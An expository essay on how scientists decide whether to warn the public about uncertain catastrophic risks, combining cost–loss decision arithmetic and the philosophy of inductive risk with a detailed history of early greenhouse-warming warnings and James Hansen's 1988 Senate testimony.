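# When Scientists Should Go Public About Uncertain Catastrophic Risks

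## The choice between warning now and studying longer

Scientists sometimes suspect a large danger before they can show that it exists. Typically they have a plausible mechanism (such as a chemical reaction or a way for a virus to spread), at most a few weak measurements, and a rough idea that the harm could reach millions of people. They can go public by telling journalists, legislators or the general public about the risk. If the danger turns out to be unreal, or far smaller than stated, the warning was a false alarm. They can also keep studying until the evidence is firm, but by then the cheap or effective ways of preventing the harm may be gone, and the result is a late warning. The chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina faced this choice in 1974, when they told a press conference that the gases in spray cans would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, years before anyone had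 measured a loss.

Governments face the same problem when deciding whether to act on a warning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment written for policymakers, described an "evidence dilemma" over artificial intelligence, in which waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make the harm impossible to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned of the opposite danger, that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

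### Who hears the warning, and in what order

Scientists rarely take a warning straight from the laboratory to the newspapers. Escalation, the movement of a warning to a wider or more powerful audience, usually starts with colleagues. They may find a mistake in an afternoon, with little harm to anyone, but they cannot stop the activity that may be dangerous. Publishing in a journal adds review by referees and a permanent record, but it takes months. The article is then public, though few people outside the field will read it. A funder or government agency can pay for better measurements and sometimes restrict the activity, but it may also have its own reasons for wanting the work to continue.

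Beyond that point the audience grows quickly. An expert panel, such as one convened by a national academy, brings in people with no stake in the original claim. Its report carries more weight than one researcher's word, but it may take a year or more and tends to contain only what every member will endorse. A legislature can compel people to act. The press reaches the general public, including the legislators' voters, and a headline can't be taken back once people have read it. Scientists sometimes skip steps or take them in a different order, and some of the most bitter disputes have been about that.

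Scientists can keep studying a risk at every one of these steps, and a press conference often brings in money for more measurements. They therefore have to choose what to say, to whom and when. The content matters as much as the audience, and "someone should measure this" needs much less evidence than "ban this now" because being wrong about it does much less harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) base a regulatory programme on that difference in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that defenders of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985 used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that regulation should first aim to find and study the risks of AI.

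### A simple rule

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and B the benefit of a timely warning about a real danger (the harm it prevents, less what prevention costs). Count silence as zero. A warning then gains B with probability p and loses F with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

pB − (1 − p)F

The expected net benefit of warning is above zero when p exceeds F/(F + B), where p is the probability that the risk is real, B is the benefit of warning if it is real, and F is the harm from a false alarm. If B is five times F, the scientist should warn at any probability above one in six.

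Weather forecasters use the same rule, which they call the cost–loss model. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Running up the hill costs the villagers C whether or not they find a wolf, and a wolf that nobody chases off costs them L, so the boy should cry wolf when p exceeds C/L. (This is the same threshold, with F = C and B = L − C.) Roulston and Smith priced an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and three sheep at $600, so the threshold is 10%. As many as 90% of the boy's alarms could then be false and he would still serve the village well. According to a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, when the loss is a hundred times the cost of responding, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack. The post adds that the boy in the fable lied, whereas people now use "crying wolf" for honest warnings that turn out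 to be false alarms.

### What a year of study is worth

The simple rule compares warning with silence. The usual alternative to warning is more research, and that takes a worked example.

Suppose p is 0.3, F is 10 and B is 50, with F and B in the same unit. The threshold is 10/60, or about 17%, and warning now is worth 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 10 = 8. The scientist could instead spend a year on a study that detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none, and then warn only if the study finds a danger. By then people would have less time to act, so the benefit of warning would shrink to B′. Studying first is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × B′ − 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.24B′ − 0.7.

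| Choice | Benefit of a warning when it comes | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn now | 50 | 8 |
| Study first, delay costs nothing | 50 | 11.3 |
| Study first, short delay cost | 45 | 10.1 |
| Study first, break-even | 36.25 | 8 |
| Study first, heavy delay cost | 25 | 5.3 |

The year of study removes nine in ten of the false alarms, a gain of 6.3. It also misses one real danger in five, a loss of 3 even if the delay itself did no harm. With these numbers, the study is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the benefit of warning by no more than about a quarter.

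The benefit of warning shrinks at a rate that depends on lead time, the time between a warning and the last moment at which acting on it still prevents the harm. Another year of study gives up few of the options for preventing a danger thirty years away, but most of them if the danger is eighteen months away. Some systems also respond so slowly that harm keeps growing, or becomes permanent, after its cause stops. This is called lock-in, and it is dangerous because the benefit of warning shrinks without any visible sign.

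Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, worked out a general version for weather. The organiser of a Saturday event can cancel on Thursday for a small fee, or wait for Friday's better forecast and then either cancel for a larger fee or go ahead and risk the full loss. Cancelling on Thursday makes sense only if it costs less than cancelling on Friday. If it does, the decision depends on two probabilities that ordinary forecasts do not include: the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to cancel, and the chance of bad weather on Saturday if Friday's forecast is not that bad. In the example above, these correspond to the 31% chance that the study raises a flag and the 9% chance that the danger is real even though the study found nothing. A scientist who asks for another year of data should have at least a rough idea of both.

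Under the same assumptions, the study is useful only if the scientist's initial probability of danger is between about 2.4% and 47%. Above that range, even a clean result would leave the probability above the threshold for warning, so the scientist should warn at once if delay does any harm. Below it, a warning would not be justified even if the study flagged a danger.

A private warning can also change which option is better. Suppose a year of complete silence would cut the benefit to 25, but confidentially warning the responsible agency would let officials prepare, so that the benefit falls only to 45. The value of studying first then rises from 5.3 to 10.1, minus the drawbacks of the private warning, and it beats an immediate public warning if those drawbacks total less than 2.1. This is the strongest argument for telling officials before newspapers, but it fails if the officials do nothing.

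### What the arithmetic leaves out

Scientists rarely have a well-tested estimate of p. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days, but there is no comparable record for a risk like ozone depletion. Still, the rule only requires scientists to judge whether p is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 17% and estimates run from 20% to 60%, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If estimates run from 1% to 40%, the decision depends on which are right. For very large harms, the judgement is harder. As B grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and scientists end up arguing over whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million, where intuition is unreliable. Taken literally, the rule would have them warn the public about almost every catastrophe they can imagine.

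Abraham Wald's minimax criterion lets statisticians choose without probabilities by picking the option whose worst result is least bad. In the example, wrongly keeping silent forgoes 50 and wrongly warning loses 10, so of these two options minimax favours warning, however weak the suspicion. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called this "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because it assumes that every choice will lead to its worst result. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but complained that no one had explained when. The precautionary principle, under which governments act against serious threats before they have proof, has the same problem.

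The calculation also omits lost credibility, and the advice depends heavily on it. If a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning, F is larger than it looks. If F rises from 10 to 20, warning now is worth only 1, while studying first is worth 4.6 even if the delay halves the benefit to 25. The advice flips although the danger and the study haven't changed. How much trust a false alarm destroys is an empirical question. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, reports that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, but that a high proportion of false alarms does weaken the response.

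Roulston and Smith built this effect into their model by letting compliance rise with the forecaster's threshold. In the simplest version, for a harm that costs far more than the precautions, including it raises the best threshold from near zero to about 58%, close to the 60% at which Britain's Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather. But they found that raising the threshold reduced the expected cost by less than 5% when confident forecasts were rare and the public was very impatient. Unprecedented catastrophes look more like this last case, because confident forecasts of them hardly ever come in time. A scientist who waits for 60% confidence may therefore never give a warning.

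A warning can also do harm when the danger is real. People may panic, or switch to a substitute that is worse. The warning may also be an information hazard, which is true information that causes harm as it spreads, for instance by showing an attacker which pathogen to build. If the warning does harm H whether or not the danger is real, the threshold rises to (F + H)/(F + B). In the example, an H of 5 raises it from 17% to 25%. If H is larger than B, no probability justifies going public, although a private warning may still be right. When many researchers know the same secret, the one most inclined to publish decides for all of them, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

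### Whether scientists should weigh the costs at all

F and B are value judgements. Setting them requires someone to decide how bad a needless ban on a product is compared with some number of extra cancers, and it is not obvious that a chemist should make that decision. Philosophers have debated this problem since the mid-twentieth century as "inductive risk", the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

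Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we want far more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

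The 5% significance level customary in journal articles limits how often researchers report an effect that does not exist, but it does not reflect how much harm a missed catastrophe would do. Evidence can therefore be too weak for a researcher to claim in a paper that a danger exists, yet strong enough to justify a warning that it may.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. For example, a doctor about to inoculate a child against polio needs to be more certain that the batch of vaccine contains no active virus than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, so no single verdict on the batch can be right for both. A standard of certainty strict enough for the child gives the vet the wrong answer. The scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet decide.

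Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting only probabilities. To announce that the probability is p, Rudner wrote, is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, and acceptance requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but this leaves it unclear what they are doing when they report a probability. Jeffrey admitted "great difficulties" with the position, including its need for a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability. Much good practice still follows it. Roulston and Smith recommend probabilistic forecasts for a similar reason, because a forecast of "storm tomorrow" contains hidden assumptions about what precautions cost the listeners and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

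The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), raised two objections to Jeffrey's division of labour. First, people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, so scientists bear some responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong. Second, scientists risk error long before they have a probability to report, at stages no decision-maker sees.

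Douglas's main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators came to rely on the study. Pathologists have examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and they counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its regulation after the new reading. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to understate the risk to the public, while one who calls them all malignant will tend to impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats had received which dose would not have solved this, because the livers of the heavily dosed rats were visibly poisoned. Any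 probability that reached a regulator therefore depended on how pathologists had classified the borderline growths.

Only more study can reduce both false positives and false negatives. For a given test, reducing one increases the other, and better tests are expensive. Douglas cites roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study with 200 rats. With 50 animals per group, such a study cannot detect a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, though in a human population that rise would affect an enormous number of people.

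"Making claims is performing an action", Douglas (2009) writes in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, and it carries some of the ordinary responsibilities for action. But Douglas adds that values must not dictate belief, since wanting something to be true does not make it true. A scientist who puts the chance of a disaster at 10% may warn the public because the harm would be vast, but may not report the chance as 50% for that reason.

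The dispute continues. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, and rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. Steele thinks these scientists must make value judgements for practical reasons. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply to Brian MacGillivray, who wants risk assessment to stay value-free. They concede that the criticism defeats some versions of the argument, but maintain that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

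For the decision to go public, Jeffrey's advice is good but incomplete. A scientist who states a probability or a range, and explains the basis for it, lets other people apply their own F and B. But Jeffrey's scheme doesn't help the scientist choose whom to tell, and announcing an estimate of ten per cent at a press conference has very different consequences from publishing it in a journal.

### Judging a warning afterwards

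A warning that works prevents the harm, so it then looks much like a false alarm. Only a real danger that people ignored leaves visible damage. If scientists gave a hundred warnings, each at an accurate probability of 30%, and governments heeded them all in time, about thirty of the dangers would have been real, but the public would see no catastrophes.

The year 2000 computer bug illustrates the preparedness paradox, in which people take the absence of a disaster as evidence that precautions were unnecessary, even though the precautions may have prevented it. Many programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared failures when 1999 gave way to 2000. Programmers repaired a great many systems, and little went wrong. Slate later recalled that people concluded "the whole thing had been a ruse", but pointed out that a quiet New Year's Day was just as consistent with the repairs having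 worked.

False alarms are also hard to identify once people have acted on them, because whoever raised the alarm can claim that the action prevented a disaster. The policy's results usually don't settle the question. As Douglas observes, policies are rarely good tests of the science behind them. If cancer rates fall after regulators restrict a pollutant, other rules or changed habits may explain the fall.

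Investigators can find better evidence than the outcome itself. They can measure the mechanism directly, for example by checking whether a suspect chemical reaches the place where it is supposed to do damage and reacts there as predicted. They can compare places that acted with places that did not. They can also model what would have happened if nobody had acted, though such a model often rests on the same theory as the warning and so cannot independently confirm that theory.

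A warning that proves false may still have been right to give. Roulston and Smith note that even perfect probability forecasts would produce false alarms, and that nobody can judge such a forecast by a single event. Whether a scientist was right to warn therefore depends not on whether the danger was real, but on the estimates of p, F and B that were reasonable at the time and on how much of B would have been lost by waiting another year.

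## Greenhouse warming: official reports, then a public claim in 1988

For three decades, scientists who suspected that burning coal and oil would warm the planet told mainly one another and government officials. James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, took the claim to the public on 23 June 1988, when he told a US Senate committee that the warming had begun. Official reports had covered most of the physics for years, but Hansen added that the effect was already visible in temperature records. Many of his colleagues thought he had spoken too soon.

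### What officials heard before 1979

In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, published a study on how quickly the sea absorbs carbon dioxide. Many scientists had assumed the ocean would take up nearly all the gas people released. Revelle and Suess found that the chemistry of seawater limits the uptake, and they described the burning of fossil fuels as a "large scale geophysical experiment". They wanted measurements but did not suggest burning less fuel. Their colleague Charles Keeling began continuous measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide in 1958, and by 1979 the concentration had risen from about 314 to 334 parts per million.

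In 1965, a panel led by Revelle contributed an appendix on carbon dioxide to a pollution report for President Lyndon Johnson. The panel forecast that the gas would increase by about a quarter by 2000 and might change the climate noticeably. The only remedy it discussed was spreading reflective particles on the ocean.

The literature review by Peterson (2008) shows that climate scientists in the 1970s had no consensus that an ice age was coming, although they are sometimes accused of raising a false alarm about one. It also shows that papers on greenhouse warming outnumbered papers on cooling even between 1965 and 1979.

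The glaciologist John Mercer published a much more specific warning in *Nature* in 1978. The West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock well below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge hold it back. Mercer argued that if fossil fuel use kept growing, warming could destroy the shelves within about fifty years, after which the ice sheet would break up and raise the sea by about five metres. He wrote that an early sign would be the break-up of ice shelves on the Antarctic Peninsula, starting in the north. The Larsen A shelf collapsed there in 1995 and Larsen B in 2002, and the glaciers behind Larsen B then sped up. Mercer was right about the mechanism and the early sign, but his timing looks too early, since the West Antarctic ice sheet is now losing mass and has not collapsed.

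Greenhouse warming became a political issue in 1979 because President Jimmy Carter wanted to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, which would release more carbon dioxide than oil. Physicists from JASON, a panel that usually advised the US government on defence, had just estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2–3°C. They concluded that the uncertainties were too great to justify "far-reaching actions". Yet their lead author, Gordon MacDonald, wrote in the *Washington Post* that year that subsidising synthetic fuels would be a mistake. These positions are compatible because it takes less evidence to oppose a new subsidy than to restrict all fossil fuels.

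*Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) reports that MacDonald's article caught the attention of Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. The White House science office also wanted an independent check. The Academy turned to the meteorologist Jule Charney, who gathered eight other scientists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for five days in July.

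### The Charney report

Charney, Arakawa and colleagues (1979), in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, asked only how well anyone could predict the climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. They estimated, to within 25%, that doubling the gas directly adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre to the Earth's surface and lower atmosphere. The resulting warming puts more water vapour into the air, which traps more heat. The more realistic computer models, which include this feedback, gave a warming of 2–3.5°C. They then looked for anything that might cancel the warming, such as an increase in low cloud, and found nothing strong enough.

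*Carbon Dioxide and Climate: A Scientific Assessment* (1979) put the most probable warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 3°C, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C either way. In statistics, half of all errors fall within the probable error, so, taken strictly, the estimate left an even chance that the true figure lay outside the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C.

The panel made no policy recommendation. The report's best-known sentence comes from the foreword by Verner Suomi, chair of the Academy's Climate Research Board: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." At a meeting that October, the board complained that readers had taken a hurried study for its official position, and it asked for more orderly procedures in future.

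Few members of the public noticed. *Science* magazine summed up the findings in the headline "Gloomsday Predictions Have No Fault", and the *New York Times* covered them on an inside page, according to a history published by the American Institute of Physics.

### Why proof arrives late

Suomi's warning rested on the ocean's capacity to absorb heat. Most of the extra heat goes into seawater, so the air warms more slowly than it would over dry land. Scientists had usually assumed that only the top 70 metres or so mattered and that the atmosphere would catch up within about a decade. Charney and colleagues thought that the waters below could absorb much more heat, which would delay the full warming by several decades but not prevent it. They wrote that people might get no clear sign of it until "an appreciable climate change is inevitable".

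A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Let λ be the eventual warming for each extra watt per square metre. With Charney's numbers, λ is 3/4, or 0.75°C. Let C be the heat needed to warm the water under one square metre of sea by 1°C. The temperature then trails its eventual value by a lag of about

τ = Cλ

For 70 metres of water, C is about 290 million joules and τ is about seven years. For 500 metres, τ is about fifty years.

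Now suppose that emissions raise the eventual warming by r = 0.03°C each year. After t years the measured warming is

r[t − τ(1 − e^(−t/τ))]

Suppose also that scientists refuse to announce a detection until they have measured 0.4°C, roughly the warming Hansen reported in 1988.

| Depth of water that warms with the air | Lag | Years until 0.4°C of warming | Eventual warming by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
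| None | 0 years | 13 | 0.4°C |
| 70 metres | 7 years | 20 | 0.6°C |
| 500 metres | 50 years | 42 | 1.2°C |

A deep ocean triples the time needed to prove warming, and by then the eventual warming is three times the warming measured so far. This slow response makes the danger look smaller and waiting look safer. This is lock-in, and it uses up lead time while measured temperatures still look reassuring.

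Parts of the real ocean warm at different rates, unlike a single well-stirred tank, so the true lag is a mixture of short and long ones. The last column also assumes that carbon dioxide stays at the level it has reached. If people stopped emitting it altogether, the ocean and forests would slowly reduce the concentration. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, judged in 2021 that this would roughly cancel the warming still to come. But no country can replace its power stations and vehicles in a year, and temperatures would stay high for centuries after emissions stopped.

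### The dispute over *Changing Climate*

Congress approved Carter's synthetic fuels programme in 1980 and asked the Academy for a full study of carbon dioxide, including its economic and social effects. While preparing for the study, a small Academy group under the economist Thomas Schelling argued in a letter for more research: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." Whether that was a sound bet depended on how much lead time remained and how quickly the world could change its energy supply.

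The Academy's committee, under the physicist William Nierenberg, published the nearly 500-page *Changing Climate* in October 1983. Most of its chapters made the danger seem more distant. The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe expected carbon dioxide to double around 2070, rather than in 2035 as implied by the common assumption that fossil fuel use would grow 4.3% a year. Revelle expected the sea to rise about 70 centimetres in a century. At a workshop he held on West Antarctica in 1982, specialists had judged it highly unlikely that the ice sheet could disappear in less than 200 years. A panel under Gunter Weller found that the temperature record did not yet confirm any warming from carbon dioxide. The committee wrote that it was "deeply concerned", and recommended research rather than changes in energy policy.

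In a 2008 article, *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*, the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that scientists were moving towards a consensus for action by 1980, and that the committee's chairman rewrote the report's summary to play down the physical scientists' concerns and favour the economists. Nierenberg and colleagues replied two years later, using the committee's minutes, letters and peer reviews. Nicolas Nierenberg and Victoria Tschinkel are the chairman's children, so they have a personal interest in the dispute, but readers can check the documents they cite.

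Those documents mostly support the family against the charge that the chairman imposed his own view. The Academy's climate board chose him to lead its carbon dioxide work a year before Ronald Reagan's election, so it can't have chosen him to please Reagan. Congress had asked for an assessment of economic effects, which explains why economists took part. Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, wrote the synthesis, and the chairman edited it. The statement that warming would probably fall in the lower half of Charney's range came from Weller's panel, though the historians had complained that the chairman inserted it without evidence. According to the minutes of one meeting, the chairman called an optimistic theory about ocean circulation "speculative", whereas the historians had presented him as its advocate.

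The peer reviews also support this. All but two of the outside reviewers thought the report's balance was about right. One of the two wanted the committee to do more to calm "extreme visions" of climate change. The other, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, thought the whole report gave an impression of "let's cool it" and wanted it to endorse nuclear power prominently.

The defence has gaps. The draft that the reviewers saw and the committee's replies to them could not be found, so nobody can tell how far the text changed in response. Minutes also rarely record objections that people chose not to raise. The most direct testimony that no member objected comes from an email that John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, wrote 24 years later. But in November 1983 Perry had jokingly written to the chairman that they must have slipped up, because everyone liked the report and nobody was picking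 a fight, which would be an odd thing to write if the chairman had just overruled half his committee.

The two sides also mean different things by consensus. By 1980 most specialists agreed that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but not on how bad the warming would be or what to do about it. As individuals, MacDonald and the ecologist George Woodwell opposed synthetic fuels, but neither the JASON physicists nor Charney's panel called for cuts in fossil fuel use. In the same week as *Changing Climate*, the Environmental Protection Agency published a far more alarming forecast of more than 5°C of warming by 2100. Its staff also concluded that a ban on coal was politically impossible and recommended research on adapting to the heat.

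The committee therefore held the mainstream view, which may have understated the risk. Weller's panel inferred that the climate's sensitivity was low because the planet had warmed so little for the carbon dioxide added. Such an inference is risky when the ocean delays warming and haze from burning coal hides some of it by reflecting sunlight. The panel did say its inference held only if no other influences had intervened. In 2021 the IPCC put the likely warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, a range that excludes much of the lower half of Charney's. Reagan administration officials used *Changing Climate* to dismiss the agency's report as overblown.

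### What Hansen told the Senate

Hansen followed the usual steps before going public. By June 1988, the *Journal of Geophysical Research* had accepted a paper on climate simulations by him and seven colleagues, and NASA and the White House budget office had cleared his written testimony with small changes. In *1988*, a draft memoir chapter, Hansen (2021) recalls that he also telephoned the environmental lobbyist Rafe Pomerance the day before the hearing to ask for good press coverage, because "I'm going to make a pretty strong statement." On the morning of the hearing, an official at a NASA meeting of about 30 scientists remarked that "no respectable scientist" would say that human-made warming had already appeared, and Hansen answered that he knew one who was about to.

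Washington was above 38°C that day, and a drought had dried up stretches of the Mississippi. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) told the senators that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, and that he could ascribe the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". He added that in his computer model the effect was already large enough to change the odds of extreme events such as summer heat waves.

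Hansen's famous 99 percent figure belongs to a step between his first and second conclusions. The planet had warmed by about 0.4°C relative to the 1950 to 1980 average. Annual global temperature typically differs from its 30-year average by 0.13°C (one standard deviation), so the warming was about three standard deviations. Hansen put the chance of an accidental warming that large at about 1%, and concluded "with 99 percent confidence" that the warming was a real trend.

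Hansen made a separate and looser argument that greenhouse gases were the cause, and his 99 percent confidence did not apply to it. He said the observed warming matched his model's predictions, the upper atmosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, and high latitudes were warming more than low ones. He told the senators that these signals were "at best just beginning to emerge". Within a day, however, Philip Shabecoff reported on the front page of the *New York Times* that Hansen was 99 percent certain that carbon dioxide and other gases had caused the warming. Hansen nevertheless remembers the article as accurate.

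Even as evidence of a real trend, the figure was less secure than it sounded. If there were no trend, warming this large would have a 1% chance of occurring, but that doesn't mean there was only a 1% chance that the observed warming was accidental. If a scientist starts with even odds that the trend is real, and thinks a real trend would produce this much warming half the time, the evidence raises the probability of a real trend to 98%. If the scientist starts at 10%, the evidence raises it to only 85%.

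The 1% figure was also open to dispute. The ocean can keep the planet warm or cool for decades, and scientists can learn little about such slow swings from the scatter of single years around an average. If natural swings could produce a warming of 0.4°C one time in ten, the scientist who started with even odds would end at 83%. That is strong grounds for concern and well above the 17% threshold in the earlier worked example, but it falls short of what scientists usually require for a detection. Weller's panel had declined to announce a detection five years earlier because the fluctuations of the past century were large and poorly explained. Hansen had five more years of data and a strong physical reason to expect the warming, so he had good reason to start with better than even odds.

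### The drought remark

After the hearing, television newscasts and many newspapers reported that a NASA scientist had blamed the greenhouse effect for the drought. Hansen had told the senators that "we cannot blame a specific drought" on the greenhouse effect, but he had also said that in his model the Midwest and Southeast tended to heat up. He explained that the Atlantic off the American coast warmed more slowly than the land, which raised the air pressure along the coast and drew warm air north.

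Hansen had added this after talking with a colleague during the coffee break that morning. The model had a grid of about 1,000 kilometres and no moving ocean currents, so it was a poor guide to the weather of any one region. Hansen now calls the comment a mistake. Decades later, with a better ocean in the model, he and his colleagues found that the waters off the East Coast had warmed more than average, the opposite of what his explanation required.

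Jerome Namias, the country's most respected weather forecaster, was so angry that he shook his fist when someone tried to defend Hansen's testimony at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences. The geochemist Wallace Broecker telephoned Hansen and offered to read out a written clarification from him, which would have to admit some fault. Hansen suspected that the members were considering him for election to the Academy.

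He refused for two reasons. Namias maintained that the drought had "no connection whatever" with the greenhouse effect, and Hansen did not believe that either. He also feared that reporters would seize on a small flaw and discredit everything else he had said.

The second reason is weaker, because a scientist who withholds a correction to protect a warning loses some of the credibility the warning depends on. A two-sentence note could have withdrawn the explanation about the Atlantic and kept the three conclusions. Hansen did try to correct the public misunderstanding. Three days after the hearing, he brought two large dice to a Sunday television programme. One had two red sides to represent hot summers in the old climate, and the other had four for the end of the century. The dice addressed the viewers' mistake but not Hansen's own, which was the one Namias objected to.

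### Colleagues and the budget office

Many specialists disputed the testimony over the following year. A workshop in Washington included what one observer called a "get Jim Hansen" session. In January 1989 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a study that found no warming trend in the 48 contiguous states since 1895. Hansen responded by working with Thomas Karl, who had co-written the study and was the government's leading expert on temperature records. After correcting for growing cities, relocated weather stations and other errors, they found that the United States had warmed by 0.26°C per century, about half the global rate. Because the 48 states cover only 1.5% of the globe, their slower warming did not contradict the global trend.

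In May 1989 researchers met in Amherst, Massachusetts, where Hansen's testimony was a main subject. Richard Kerr of *Science* covered the meeting under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". As Hansen retells the article, the critics objected mainly to his leaving out the qualifications that climate modelling calls for. One participant told Kerr that in a secret ballot most of those present would say greenhouse warming was probably there. Another was bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

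Those remarks describe a group whose private estimate was well above its public one. They also contain a fair complaint, since most Americans had heard "99 percent" and a scientist who believed only "probably there" could reasonably object to that figure.

The White House, like Hansen's colleagues, wanted more caveats. Before he testified again on 8 May 1989, the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews what federal employees tell Congress, demanded three changes. The first was a paragraph describing his projections of drought and storms as estimates from evolving models, "not as reliable predictions". The second was a sentence stating that scientists did not know how much of the heating influence came from human activities and how much from nature. Officials softened it only by exempting chlorofluorocarbons, the man-made gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. Hansen had also written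 that many useful policies would make economic sense regardless of warming, and the third change had him say that any policy should have to meet that standard.

Some of the critics at Amherst might have agreed with the first paragraph. The problem was that officials wanted Hansen to present it as his own opinion. He faxed the changes to Senator Al Gore, who was running the hearing, and suggested that Gore ask about them. Gore also arranged an interview with the *New York Times*, which ran the story on the morning of the hearing.

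The tactic put pressure on the White House but drew attention away from the science. Hansen had come to explain that warming would bring heavier rain and floods as well as worse droughts. This would have corrected the one-sided impression from 1988, but hardly anyone reported it. Within a week the administration reversed its position and announced that it would seek a treaty. Hansen gives Gore's publicity much of the credit, while the journalist Nathaniel Rich attributes the reversal to talks between President George H. W. Bush's chief of staff and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The timing favours Hansen's account, though diplomats were already preparing the 1992 summit where Bush signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The Senate approved the treaty, but it set no binding limits, and world emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels have since risen by more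 than 60%.

Hansen kept his job, and the Academy elected him in 1996. An earlier, quieter warning had hurt him more. After he and his colleagues published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund their research.

### How the claims have held up

The IPCC reached Hansen's conclusion in stages. In 1990 it considered unequivocal detection unlikely for a decade or more. By 1995 it found that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence". In 2021 it called human influence on the warming "unequivocal" and put its contribution at 1.07°C since the late nineteenth century, essentially all of the warming observed. Hansen's second conclusion was correct, and he had stated it publicly about seven years before the IPCC said anything similar. His noise estimate was shaky, though, so he was right partly because he trusted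 the physics when the statistical evidence was still weak.

His projections did less well. Hansen had shown the senators three scenarios, from rapid growth in greenhouse gases to drastic cuts. In a 2020 study, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 published projections with later temperatures. Hansen's middle scenario projected about 50% more warming than occurred. Much of the error came from assuming too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons, which countries restricted to protect the ozone layer. Once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for the gases actually emitted, the model's response was consistent with the measurements, although its sensitivity of about 4.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide was above today's best estimate.

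Charney's estimate has held up well. The IPCC's central figure in 2021 was the same 3°C, and four decades of study mainly narrowed the range around it. A government that waited for that narrower range would have learned little that affected whether to start cutting emissions.

### Scientific reticence

Nearly twenty years after the hearing, a lawyer for car manufacturers asked Hansen in court to name one glaciologist who agreed publicly that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. He could not, although several had told him privately how worried they were. Hansen (2007) responded in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, arguing that scientists hold back alarming conclusions that they believe. He called one cause the "John Mercer effect", recalling that researchers treated those who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer, and that cautious scientists seemed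 to have more success getting funding. He added that journals more readily accept papers full of caveats. Referees soon criticise scientists who raise false alarms, but nobody punishes scientists for staying silent too long.

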